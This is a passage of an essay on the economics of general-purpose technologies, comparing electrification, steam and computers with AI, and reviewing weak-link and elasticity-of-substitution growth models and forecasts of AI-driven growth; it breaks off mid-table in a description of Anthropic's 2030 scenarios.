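British factories electrified later but faster than American ones and had caught up by the end of the 1930s. Output per unit of capital rose in every group of British industries and in all but two of seventeen American groups. But TFP growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright think the difference between the two countries was largely due to labor. American firms had long experience with high wages, and American high schools were producing workers who could keep learning new routines, while British apprenticeship was declining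 and little replaced it. Britain also had a bad decade for trade and an overvalued currency, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Steam

Steam took longer still. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and a century later water still supplied 48% of the power that drove machines in American factories, according to Devine's figures.

In 2004 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam contributed to growth in Britain, where it spread first. He counted both the extra capital invested in engines, railways and steamships and the productivity gains from using them. By his estimates, steam added only about 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, eighty to a hundred years after Watt's patent.

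The history of steam power supports the claim that a major technology can take generations to have a visible effect on economic growth, but it is weaker evidence that slow reorganisation caused the delay. Crafts credits the late gains to high-pressure engines, which used much less coal and could drive ships and trains economically. Watt's contemporaries couldn't have obtained those gains by reorganising their mills, because nobody had built those engines yet.

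### Computers everywhere except in the statistics

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet growth in total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States fell from an average of about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966 to 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. This puzzle became known as the productivity paradox.

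Economists gave three kinds of explanation, which *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reviews in turn. The first was that the statistics were wrong. A government commission had estimated that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, which would make output growth look lower than it was. David corrected productivity growth by that much and assumed that the error existed only after 1966, so that it would explain as much of the slowdown as possible. Growth after 1966 was still at least 0.3 percentage points below its earlier rate.

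Another explanation was that people had expected too much. The economist Daniel Sichel pointed out that computers were a small part of the economy. Between 1987 and 1993, computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and its stock grew about 17% a year, while software earned 0.7% and grew 15%. So their direct contribution to growth was:

0.9% × 17% + 0.7% × 15% ≈ 0.26 percentage points a year

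This is a good answer to Solow's remark, but as David says, it doesn't explain why the rest of productivity growth collapsed.

David preferred the third explanation, that firms were still in the middle of a long changeover. Computers provided about half a percent of the services that American businesses got from all their equipment in 1979, and nearly 14% in 1990. By this measure, computers had spread through the whole economy by the late 1980s about as far as electrification had spread through factories around 1900, so it was too early to be disappointed.

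David also thought that the personal computer had made the changeover harder. In the 1970s firms had begun to buy machines built for one job, such as word processors for contracts and insurance forms. General-purpose personal computers replaced these in the 1980s, but people used them mainly to improve individual work, producing more and better-looking reports. Many companies also kept their mainframes and used the personal computers as terminals. David compared this to group drive, in which factory owners had added motors to their existing shafts and belts.

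American output per hour then grew about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, nearly twice as fast as over the previous two decades. By then, firms had made some of the changes David thought were missing. In 1999 David and Wright described shops and warehouses that tracked goods with scanners, companies that had moved their data onto shared networks, and firms that had begun to exchange orders, invoices and payments by computer. These systems were harder to add without changing existing routines, because managers had to decide who owned the data and who did which step.

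The surge was less like the 1920s than this suggests. The consultancy McKinsey found in 2001 that six sectors accounted for nearly all of the acceleration up to 2000. Two of them, computers and semiconductors, got much better at making their own products. Two others were retail and wholesale trade, where much of the gain came from big stores, electronic links with suppliers and efficient distribution centres that Wal-Mart had developed and its competitors copied. This is a good example of reorganisation around computers, but it also involved one unusually well-run company putting pressure on the rest.

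The productivity surge that came with computers lasted about ten years, whereas David and Wright describe the 1920s as the start of a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. Productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of the 32 rich countries that Syverson (2022) examined in *The Productivity J-Curve*, and the average slowdown across all 32 was 0.9 percentage points a year.

### The productivity J-curve

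A firm that reorganises around a new technology spends money and working time on training, software and new procedures. Economists call the results intangible capital because they stay useful for years, but official statistics count much of this capital as neither output nor investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this omission affects measured productivity.

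Suppose a factory has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and design a better layout, which nobody can use until it is complete. The layout takes as much labour as 20 units of goods, so it counts as 20 units of capital. After that, all 100 workers make goods again and produce 104 units a year. If capital provides services worth 10% of its value each year, the layout adds 2 units a year to the factory's inputs.

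| | Before | While reorganising | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods made | 100 | 90 | 104 |
| Work on the layout, valued in goods | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Workers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Services of the finished layout | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Measured productivity (goods ÷ workers) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| True productivity (all output ÷ all inputs) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Productivity actually rose by 2% and never fell, but a statistician who counts only goods and workers sees it fall by 10%, then jump by nearly 16%. The measurement is too low at first because it leaves out some of the output, and too high later because it leaves out some of the input. On a graph, the running error dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

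Syverson gives a compact formula for a whole economy. It assumes that intangible capital grows as fast as ordinary capital:

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (growth of intangible investment − growth of ordinary capital)

Here η is the share of total output that goes into intangible investment. Suppose η is 5%, measured TFP grows 1% a year and ordinary capital grows 4%. Early on, when firms are rushing to reorganise, intangible investment might grow 20% a year. True TFP growth is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 16%, or 1.75%. Later, if intangible investment grows only 2%, true TFP growth is 0.95 × 1% − 0.05 × 2%, or 0.85%. The error depends on how fast intangible investment grows, so a large but steady amount causes almost no error. For example, each dollar of research and development comes with about a dollar of hidden investment, but firms have spent on it at a steady rate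 for decades, so correcting for it changes very little.

To estimate the hidden investment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used firms' stock market values. A dollar of ordinary assets is associated with about a dollar of market value. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang had found that a dollar of computer hardware and software is associated with about $12 of market value, give or take $4. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used $10 and treated the excess over $1 as intangible capital, such as new procedures and trained staff. On that basis, American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

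That number depends heavily on the $10. Well-run firms may buy more computers and also be worth more for other reasons, in which case the method would attribute the value of good management to computers. Investors can also misjudge what firms are worth, and the $12 estimate uses data from years that ended in a boom in technology shares.

Even if the estimate is right, hidden investment doesn't explain the productivity slowdown after 2004. According to Syverson, correcting for it makes the slowdown slightly larger, at least up to 2018. To explain the slowdown, the measurement error would have had to start understating growth more at about the time the slowdown began. He thought AI might just be starting to cause an error of this kind. He roughly estimated that if each dollar spent on AI in Australia in 2022 brought five dollars of hidden investment, the country's output that year was about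 0.4% higher than recorded.

### Objections to the parallel

The economist Jack Triplett argued that comparing computers with electricity teaches us little because the price of computers has fallen so much faster. David replied that the relevant price is that of the work a computer does. Software kept growing to use up the faster chips, and Sichel estimated that the price of computer services fell about 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993. The price of electric power fell 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, when electric power was about as new as the computers in Sichel's estimate, then 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920.

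David's more basic reply was that price doesn't determine how quickly a technology pays off, because the slow part is changing everything around it. That is hard to reconcile with his own history, in which factories were waiting partly for cheap utility power. Triplett seems right that a price has to fall before people adopt a technology, but wrong about what they have to do afterwards.

Using the same accounting method for steam, electricity and computers, Crafts found that computers had already made a relatively large contribution to American growth before 1995. He thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected a larger contribution sooner. If he is right, there was no unusual delay for the analogy with electricity to explain.

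Electricity may also be an odd model for other technologies. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patent records to test whether electrical inventions of the 1920s fit the pattern expected of a general-purpose technology. Electrical patents were broad when inventors filed them, but later patents cited them less, and from a narrower range of fields, than patents in other categories. Patents are only a partial record, and they don't capture changes such as a factory manager moving his machines, but the result is surprising because electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology.

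The choice of cases is also a problem. David and Wright worried that the list of general-purpose technologies was growing too long, since other scholars had added lasers, flexible manufacturing and even chemical engineering. Technologies also join the list by transforming the economy, so every item on it eventually paid off. David recalls that people in the atomic age were promised power too cheap to meter. An enthusiast in 1965 could have said that nuclear power, like the dynamo, was just waiting for the rest of the economy to adapt. A slow start therefore does little to distinguish a future success from a disappointment. Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt similarly complained in 1997 that "the long run" was an uncomfortably vague date for the payoff from computers.

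David mostly agreed about forecasting. He had found that the share of factory drive from motors on the shop floor grew 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and that computers' share of equipment services grew 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. He warned that such matches are probably coincidences. He wrote that one could conclude from the history that it was too early to give up on computers in 1990, but not that a surge would come.

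### Motors that worked and AI that did not exist

The analogy is about adoption lag, the delay between a technology working and its effect on output. In 1900 a factory owner could buy a working electric motor, but he lacked cheap power, suitable machine tools and a building designed for them. Human-level AI did not exist in 2005, so even a company willing to reorganise completely could not have used it.

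In both electrification and the failed AI forecasts, people had one input early and overestimated what it could do without the others. But factory owners needed money and new buildings for a method that Spaulding had described in 1891, while AI researchers needed methods that nobody had found, data that nobody had collected, and far more computing for training. So the forty years from the first factory motor to the surge of the 1920s can't be used to estimate how long it takes to get from a fast computer to an AI that can do the work.

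Even the forty-year lag was partly a capability lag. Before 1885, electric motors usually had less than one horsepower. Alternating-current motors came onto the market in 1892, and David dates the main parts of a general electricity supply system to about 1902 or 1903. Measured from then, the adoption lag was about twenty years. The lag also varied by country, since Britain and Japan moved faster by copying what American firms had already worked out.

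## How one scarce input limits output

Economists call inputs such as electric motors, cheap power and well-planned factories complementary, because more of one is worth little without more of the others. They have had formulas for such inputs for decades, and some now use these formulas to estimate how much richer people would be if AI did certain kinds of work at almost no cost. Many of the estimates are surprisingly small, but they depend heavily on one number that nobody has measured directly.

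The formulas calculate how much machines with given abilities add to economic output, so they can't show when AI will be able to do a particular job.

### From O-rings to weak links

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring turned brittle in the cold and leaked. The rest of the shuttle could have been flawless and the crew would still have died. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts how the accident helped inspire the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of production. In that model a product takes many steps, and its value depends on how well workers do all of them:

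value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the quality of one step, where 1 is perfect. If ten workers each reach 0.99, the product keeps about 90% of its possible value, but if each reaches 0.9, it keeps only 35%. If nine are perfect and the tenth reaches 0.5, the product loses half its value, and the other nine can't make up for it because no step can be better than perfect.

In 2011, Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, extended the idea to include firms buying from each other. Unreliable electricity makes steel more expensive, which makes machines more expensive, which makes electricity more expensive still. If half of every firm's costs go on other firms' products, a 1% loss of productivity everywhere lowers total output by about 2%. Jones called the inputs that cause these problems "weak links".

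Kremer and Jones wanted to explain why some countries are so much poorer than others, and Jones has since applied the same idea to AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer gives a person about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones has been a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic since 30 June 2026. According to his note in a Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the company approached him after he had finished the article.

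### Two tasks and one number

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using about 5% less labour for each machine. Then σ is 0.5. Economists often assume that σ stays the same however much of each input there is, which gives the "constant elasticity of substitution" production function. For two tasks, done in amounts Y₁ and Y₂, output is:

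Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 both exponents equal −1, so the formula becomes much simpler:

Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

The table keeps the second task at one unit and increases the first.

| Amount of task 1 | Output | Share of income that goes to task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0% |

Doubling the first task raises output by a third, but even an unlimited supply of it only doubles output. In this formula, output can never exceed the amount of the second task.

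As the first task becomes plentiful, its price falls faster than its quantity rises, so people spend less on it in total. Almost all the income goes to whoever does the scarce task. Jones uses this to explain why there are more radiologists today, earning more, than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans is only part of their work, and Jones argues that automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. He expects wages to fall in jobs where AI does every task, and gives Uber drivers as an example.

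The ceiling on output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks. If σ is close to zero, output is about the smaller of the two amounts, as with left and right shoes, where extra left shoes add nothing. If σ is 0.8 and the two tasks start out equal, an unlimited supply of one raises output 16-fold. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, because enough of one task can make up for a shortage of the other.

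### What free software would be worth

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also of Stanford, use the same formula with many tasks. They ask what would happen if machines could do some of those tasks in unlimited amounts. The answer depends only on σ and s, the share of all spending that goes to the tasks machines could do.

Raise both sides of the production function to the power (σ−1)/σ, and the right side becomes a sum with one term for each task. In a competitive market, each task's part of that sum equals its share of total cost. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so a task's term shrinks to zero as the amount of the task becomes unlimited. The sum therefore loses the fraction s and keeps 1 − s:

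(new Y)^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) × (old Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

new Y ÷ old Y = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1 ÷ 0.98, a gain of about 2%.

| Share of spending made free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.08 times | Unlimited |
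| 30% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 4.2 times | Unlimited |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 160,000 times | Unlimited |

The choice of σ matters more as machines take over a larger share of the work. If they take over only software, every value below 1 in the table gives a gain of less than a tenth. If they take over work that makes up 30% of spending, the economy could grow modestly or quadruple, depending on σ.

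Jones and Tonetti also estimate the effect of automating all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker does with a computer. They assume this work accounts for half of all labour pay, or about a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, doing all of it for free would raise GDP by slightly less than a fifth. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's journal article gives a 19% rise for replacing half of all inputs, which matches the formula at σ = 0.2.

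The formula leaves the output of every other task unchanged, as if displaced workers did no other work. This lowers the estimates independently of weak links. If those workers moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there, the exponent would become 1/(σ−1), and the gain from automating all cognitive work at σ = 0.3 would be about 78%. The actual gain is probably between 19% and 78%, since most accountants can't quickly become electricians. Jones and Tonetti present the calculation as a warm-up, and in their full model labour does move to the tasks that machines can't yet do.

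### Why computers earn a smaller share of income

Computing has become far cheaper and more plentiful. If σ were above 1, computers would have taken a growing share of income as businesses used them in place of other inputs. Jones and Tonetti found that information technology earned about 3.7% of income in American private business before the late 1990s and about 4.3% at the peak of the dot-com boom. Its share has since fallen to 3.0%, which supports the idea that computing is complementary to the rest of the economy.

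The fall in computing's share shows that σ is below 1, but not how far below. If businesses' use of computing grew a thousandfold relative to total output and they kept using it for the same tasks, then with σ at 0.3, computing's share would have fallen by a factor of ten million. It actually fell by less than a third from its peak.

Two explanations fit. Businesses may have kept finding new work for computers, with each new use pushing the share back up, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. Or σ may be much closer to 1. A value of about 0.95 would produce the observed fall without any new uses, and free software would then raise output by nearly half. New uses are easy to see in any office, but we need other evidence to choose σ.

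The figures also come from a December 2024 government release. Spending on AI data centres has grown greatly since then, and the share may have risen again.

### How much automation has contributed since 1950

Jones worked out an earlier version of this approach with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which treated AI as the latest stage of automation that began at least 200 years ago. They showed that bottlenecks could hold growth back and that full automation could make it explode, but they did not measure either effect. Jones and Tonetti try to measure both with American data.

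In Jones and Tonetti's model, people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever costs less. A firm therefore switches to a machine when its cost falls to that of a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti conclude that in one sense automation has contributed nothing to growth. They compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms, which is almost none if you count only the first year of Apple or Google, and nearly all of it if you count everything those firms did later.

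They divide the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

TFP growth = improvement shared by all tasks + capital's share of income × how much faster machines improve than people

For private business between 1950 and 2023, this comes to roughly:

1.2% a year ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The −0.1% is what remains of growth in the productivity of labour after subtracting the effect of automation. The productivity of labour grew 2.3% a year, after an adjustment for labour's share of income. When machines take over some tasks, the same workers can put more labour into each remaining task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At σ = 0.3, this alone would raise the productivity of labour by 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4% a year. Subtracting that from 2.3% leaves −0.1% a year for people improving at any given task.

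The official figures already exclude the effect of longer schooling. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably not be much better than one from 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

They then work out what would have happened if firms had automated no tasks beyond those that machines already did in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at their historical rate, but only at those tasks. As in the two-task table, the tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. TFP growth would have been at least 87% lower.

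| Sector | Automation frozen in | Actual TFP growth a year | Growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3% | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987 | 12.8% | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 57% |
| Retail | 1987 | 1.7% | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1987 | 1.8% | 50% |

Private business as a whole loses the most, mainly because Jones and Tonetti freeze it 37 years earlier than most individual industries. The calculation also assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as fast even if firms couldn't put them to new uses. Jones and Tonetti admit that research would probably have shifted, so 87% is an accounting result and not an estimate of what would have happened in a frozen economy.

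If the estimate is roughly right, better machines have raised growth mainly because people kept finding more tasks to use them for. Faster computers used only for the tasks of 1950 would eventually have added very little.

### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on finding new ideas, which improve machines. Better machines lead firms to automate more tasks, which raises output and lets the economy spend more on research.

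The model has two scenarios for how fast machines improve. In one, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the pace of American private business, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, every machine improves at the pace of the computer industry, 9.5 points faster.

At the private business pace, income per person grows 2% a year initially and only 2.5% a year by 2075. In 2060 it is 13% higher than it would be without acceleration. Jones and Tonetti also vary the share of tasks that machines can never do, which makes almost no difference for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, but if people must always do 3% of tasks, it falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

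At the computer industry's pace, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which means only that the equations stop making sense at that date. The scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice the usual American rate, so its projections for the first few years have already proved wrong.

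Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly each round of new ideas feeds the next. Jones and Tonetti sum this up in a number they call Φ. Growth accelerates without limit when Φ is above 1 and eventually settles at a steady rate when it is below. It is approximately:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of the whole economy

Private business: (0.5% + 1.7% ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3% ≈ 1

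Computer industry: (0.5% + 4% ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3% ≈ 2

The more exact figure for Φ in private business is 0.95, so close to 1 that a small change in σ would change the kind of future the model predicts. By the approximate formula, σ = 0.35 would put Φ just above 1 and σ = 0.2 would put it near 0.9. Over the next fifty years the difference matters much less than it seems, because an economy with Φ close to 1 changes slowly either way.

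Even when Φ is 2, the explosion takes about 40 years to reach infinity in the full model and about 23 in a rough single-equation approximation. Jones and Tonetti attribute the slowness to weak links, because growth can't explode until machines have taken over nearly all of the tasks that hold it back.

The estimates have changed with each revision. In their January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti found that freezing automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all TFP growth. They put the gain in output by 2060 at 19%, compared with 13% in the March version. In the computer-industry scenario, Jones's May slides showed growth reaching 13% by a point where the March version had just under 10%. The National Bureau of Economic Research published another version in November. The main pattern of slow acceleration has held through the revisions so far.

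### The assumed elasticity

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly, so they rely on studies of a related quantity, the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole. A 2022 review of many such studies, by Gechert and colleagues, argued for an average of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval estimated it at 0.5 to 0.7, and Young at 0.4 to 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them partly by moving tasks from people to machines, which raises the measured elasticity above what it would be if no tasks moved. So σ between tasks should be lower than the published figures, and this is the main reason to reject a value such as 0.95. If the average of 0.3 is right, the value they chose may also be too high.

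The studies look at past automation, though, and the range of σ they allow still matters. Jones and Tonetti test other values. At σ = 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 removes at least 57% of TFP growth. At σ = 0.5 it removes 134%, meaning the economy would have become less productive. The σ = 0.5 calculation also implies that productivity apart from machines fell by at least 0.9% a year for 73 years, which is hard to believe, so either σ is lower or the estimates of automation are too high.

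Other economists question whether a single number is enough. *AI and Scale* (2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models firms that must pay a fixed cost to train an AI system before they can use it. A version for computer vision projects that 23% of firms, with 60% of employment, will have automated by 2035. In that version, the elasticity between labour and AI starts above 1 and later falls below 1 as automation spreads. This elasticity includes the movement of tasks between labour and AI, so it doesn't contradict a low σ between tasks. But it does suggest that AI may replace a firm's labour easily at first and much less easily later.

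### Asking ChatGPT about 1957

The measure of automation is probably the weakest part of the study. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring a team of assistants to read the history of each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research instead. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then asked it to estimate what fraction of each task machines did in given years, such as 1957 and 1967, and averaged the estimates. For private business, the automated share of tasks rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

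ChatGPT has no reliable record of how American factories painted cars in 1957, so it has to infer much of this from scattered sources. The published instructions also look unfinished, because the ones for motor vehicles tell it to consider "the fraction of farms that have automated the task", a phrase left over from the agriculture prompt.

In the January version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results, and in March they still planned to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary. When they assumed that machines had taken over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Other improvements could then explain nearly all of the growth, and they give no figure in the results table for the share lost by freezing automation.

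That is a large effect for an error that could easily have happened. The 87% is a minimum only if ChatGPT's dates are right.

The method also needs an assumption about which tasks firms automate first, and Jones and Tonetti assume that, on average, these are the ones that use the most labour. They justify this with Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution gave people good eyes and hands but did little to make them good at chess or long calculations. The assumption seems reasonable as a broad tendency, and other researchers could test it directly.

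### A list of tasks that never changes

Jones and Tonetti's model includes only tasks that people did throughout the period, so it treats progress as new ways of doing those tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. In the model, the satellite-guided tractor makes capital better at tilling.

The model keeps the list of tasks fixed because, if every task is essential, adding a new one creates another weak link and can make the economy poorer. A version in which people invent new goods that need new tasks was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

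But essential tasks can also disappear. A factory with a motor on each machine no longer needs anyone to look after the shafts and belts, however hard that work was to automate. Jones and Tonetti could describe the change as a new way of doing a broader task, such as delivering power to machines. The number of weak links would then depend on how broadly the tasks on the list are worded, and ChatGPT chose that wording.

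*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Dominic Coey, 2026) raises a related problem with the model. The model assumes that either a person or a machine does each task, and that better computers never make a person better at a task that still needs a person. Coey thinks that many people use AI as a partner, and that growth could be faster than the model allows if AI speeds up the work only people can do. Dividing the work more finely, so that the AI drafts a letter and the person checks it, would restore the model's logic, but the gain would then depend on how much of the job is checking.

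### How quickly the weak links disappear

Coey mainly objects that the model contains nothing specific to AI. In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whichever task is holding them back. The model also does not separately represent AI that improves AI. Its settings come from several decades of data, and Coey doubts that they will hold if AI makes research more efficient. He wrote about the January version, but the March version has the same structure.

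Firms have always had reasons to automate their most expensive work, so the historical data already include some of this targeting, but they can't include the effect of a much better tool for it. Coey concedes that suggesting improvements to a model is far easier than building them in, and quotes the economists' saying that "it takes a model to beat a model".

He also suggests adding digital workers, AI systems that firms could build up like other investments. By Jones and Tonetti's own reasoning, however, finding a new way to do a task is equivalent to improving the machines that do it. So digital workers would mostly change how quickly machines improve and which tasks they can do.

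The Bayesian Investor blogger accepts more of the model and expects much faster growth, at least 30% a year by 2040. By contrast, Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think 4–5% is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. The blogger argues that AI has changed the trend since systems began, about a decade ago, to apply what they learn on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect.

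They disagree most about physical and personal work. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades:

- helping a patient with dementia through a confused night
- rewiring a renovated building
- running a kindergarten class
- negotiating a delicate business deal
- playing professional sports

The blogger expects general-purpose robots to reach about a typical person's level around the end of this decade, and expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs growth depends on. With those dates, the model should predict growth similar to the blogger's forecast, though the post doesn't report a calculation. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about when machines will be able to do the work, which economic data from before 2023 can't settle.

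The elasticity, σ, matters just as much once human labour is no longer the weak link, but it applies to a different scarce input. The blogger goes too far in writing that it stops mattering at that point, since the same post expects energy and similar limits to hold back growth after 2030. If robots do all the work and power stations are slow to build, output still depends on how easily other inputs can replace electricity.

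## The case that AI will remove its own bottlenecks

A weak link limits output only while nobody can get more of it. If the scarce input is human work and AI systems learn to do it, the supply is limited only by the number of machines available to run them. People who expect AI to transform the economy quickly think this will happen to one weak link after another. When a task limits output, its price rises, which gives firms a stronger reason to automate it. If the next shortage is electricity, AI systems can design power stations and robots can build them.

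Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly speed up economic growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. Their main reason is that AI workers can multiply. A richer country doesn't automatically have more people, but it can build more chips to run AI workers, who can then help make more chips. Erdil and Besiroglu also expected the number of AI workers to grow quickly, and output to jump if firms automated many tasks within a short period. They considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of getting AI to do what its developers want, and judged that none decisively rules out explosive growth, though this doesn't establish how likely it is.

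### When growth explodes in the models

Aghion and colleagues worked out several versions of the argument. Suppose machines do every task in making goods. Human labour drops out, and output depends on the amount of capital, K, and on how productive ideas have made it, A:

Y = A × K

If the economy saves a fraction s of its output, and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, then:

growth = s × A − δ

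Suppose an economy saves 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. If each unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year, the economy grows 5% a year. If new ideas double that output to 0.8, it grows 15%, and if they double it again, 35%. In today's economy the same ideas would raise growth only temporarily, because each extra machine adds less output than the last without extra workers to use it.

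Now suppose machines do all the research, but people still do part of the work of making goods:

yearly improvement in A = K × A^φ

Here φ measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones, and it is negative if ideas get harder to find. Capital grows roughly in step with A, so the yearly improvement in A is proportional to A^(1+φ). If φ is above zero, growth explodes and income becomes infinite at a particular date. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a value of about −2.1 for the American economy, based on earlier work by Nicholas Bloom and others. With that value, automating research alone would not be enough to make growth explode.

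If machines produce both goods and ideas, growth explodes however negative φ is, because more capital then produces more of both and the whole economy can use each idea at the same time. *Transformative growth with AI is likely*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes Charles Jones on this result but questions it. Economists choose simplifying assumptions that do little harm in the economy they are studying, but an economy without workers is so different that one of those assumptions might determine the result.

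Leaving even a small share of the work to humans also changes the result. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that people spend a growing share of their income on whatever improves slowly. Aghion and colleagues showed that this effect can keep growth steady even when machines do nearly everything, and can prevent a growth explosion when AI automates research. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, though, the last few per cent of tasks hardly mattered for decades.

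### Forecasts of double-digit growth

Moll and Imas collected several forecasts from people who work on AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said AI could push economic growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for an economy that doubles in a year at some point in the 2030s. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in October that American output could rise from about $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founder Claims AI Could Add Trillions To U.S. GDP* (2026).

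At the other end, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu has projected that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Epoch AI built a model to bring the two camps closer together. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho report that growth surged in the model more easily than they had expected, and they came to advocate moderate optimism.

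Moll and Imas suggest first estimating how much higher people's incomes will be in fifteen years, then working out the yearly growth rate this implies.

| Growth a year | Who mentions it | Output after 15 years, if it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Roughly the usual American rate | 1.3 times |
| 4–5% | Moll and Imas's baseline | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| 10–15% | Amodei | 4.2 to 8.1 times |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 51 times |
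| 100% | Douglas | About 33,000 times |

Not all of the forecasters mean that such growth would last for fifteen years. But even a few years at 30% would require the economy to build several times as many factories, power lines and houses as it has now, or to find something else worth that much to buyers.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Amodei gave his numbers in an interview. Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, published a full model in September 2026, so readers can see which assumptions produce double-digit growth. They do not assign probabilities to their three scenarios. Charles Jones, one of Korinek's coauthors, also built the weak-links model with Tonetti.

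In the model, AI's effect depends mostly on the share of the economy's tasks it can help with, the share of that work people use it for, and how much more productive it makes them there. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
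| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
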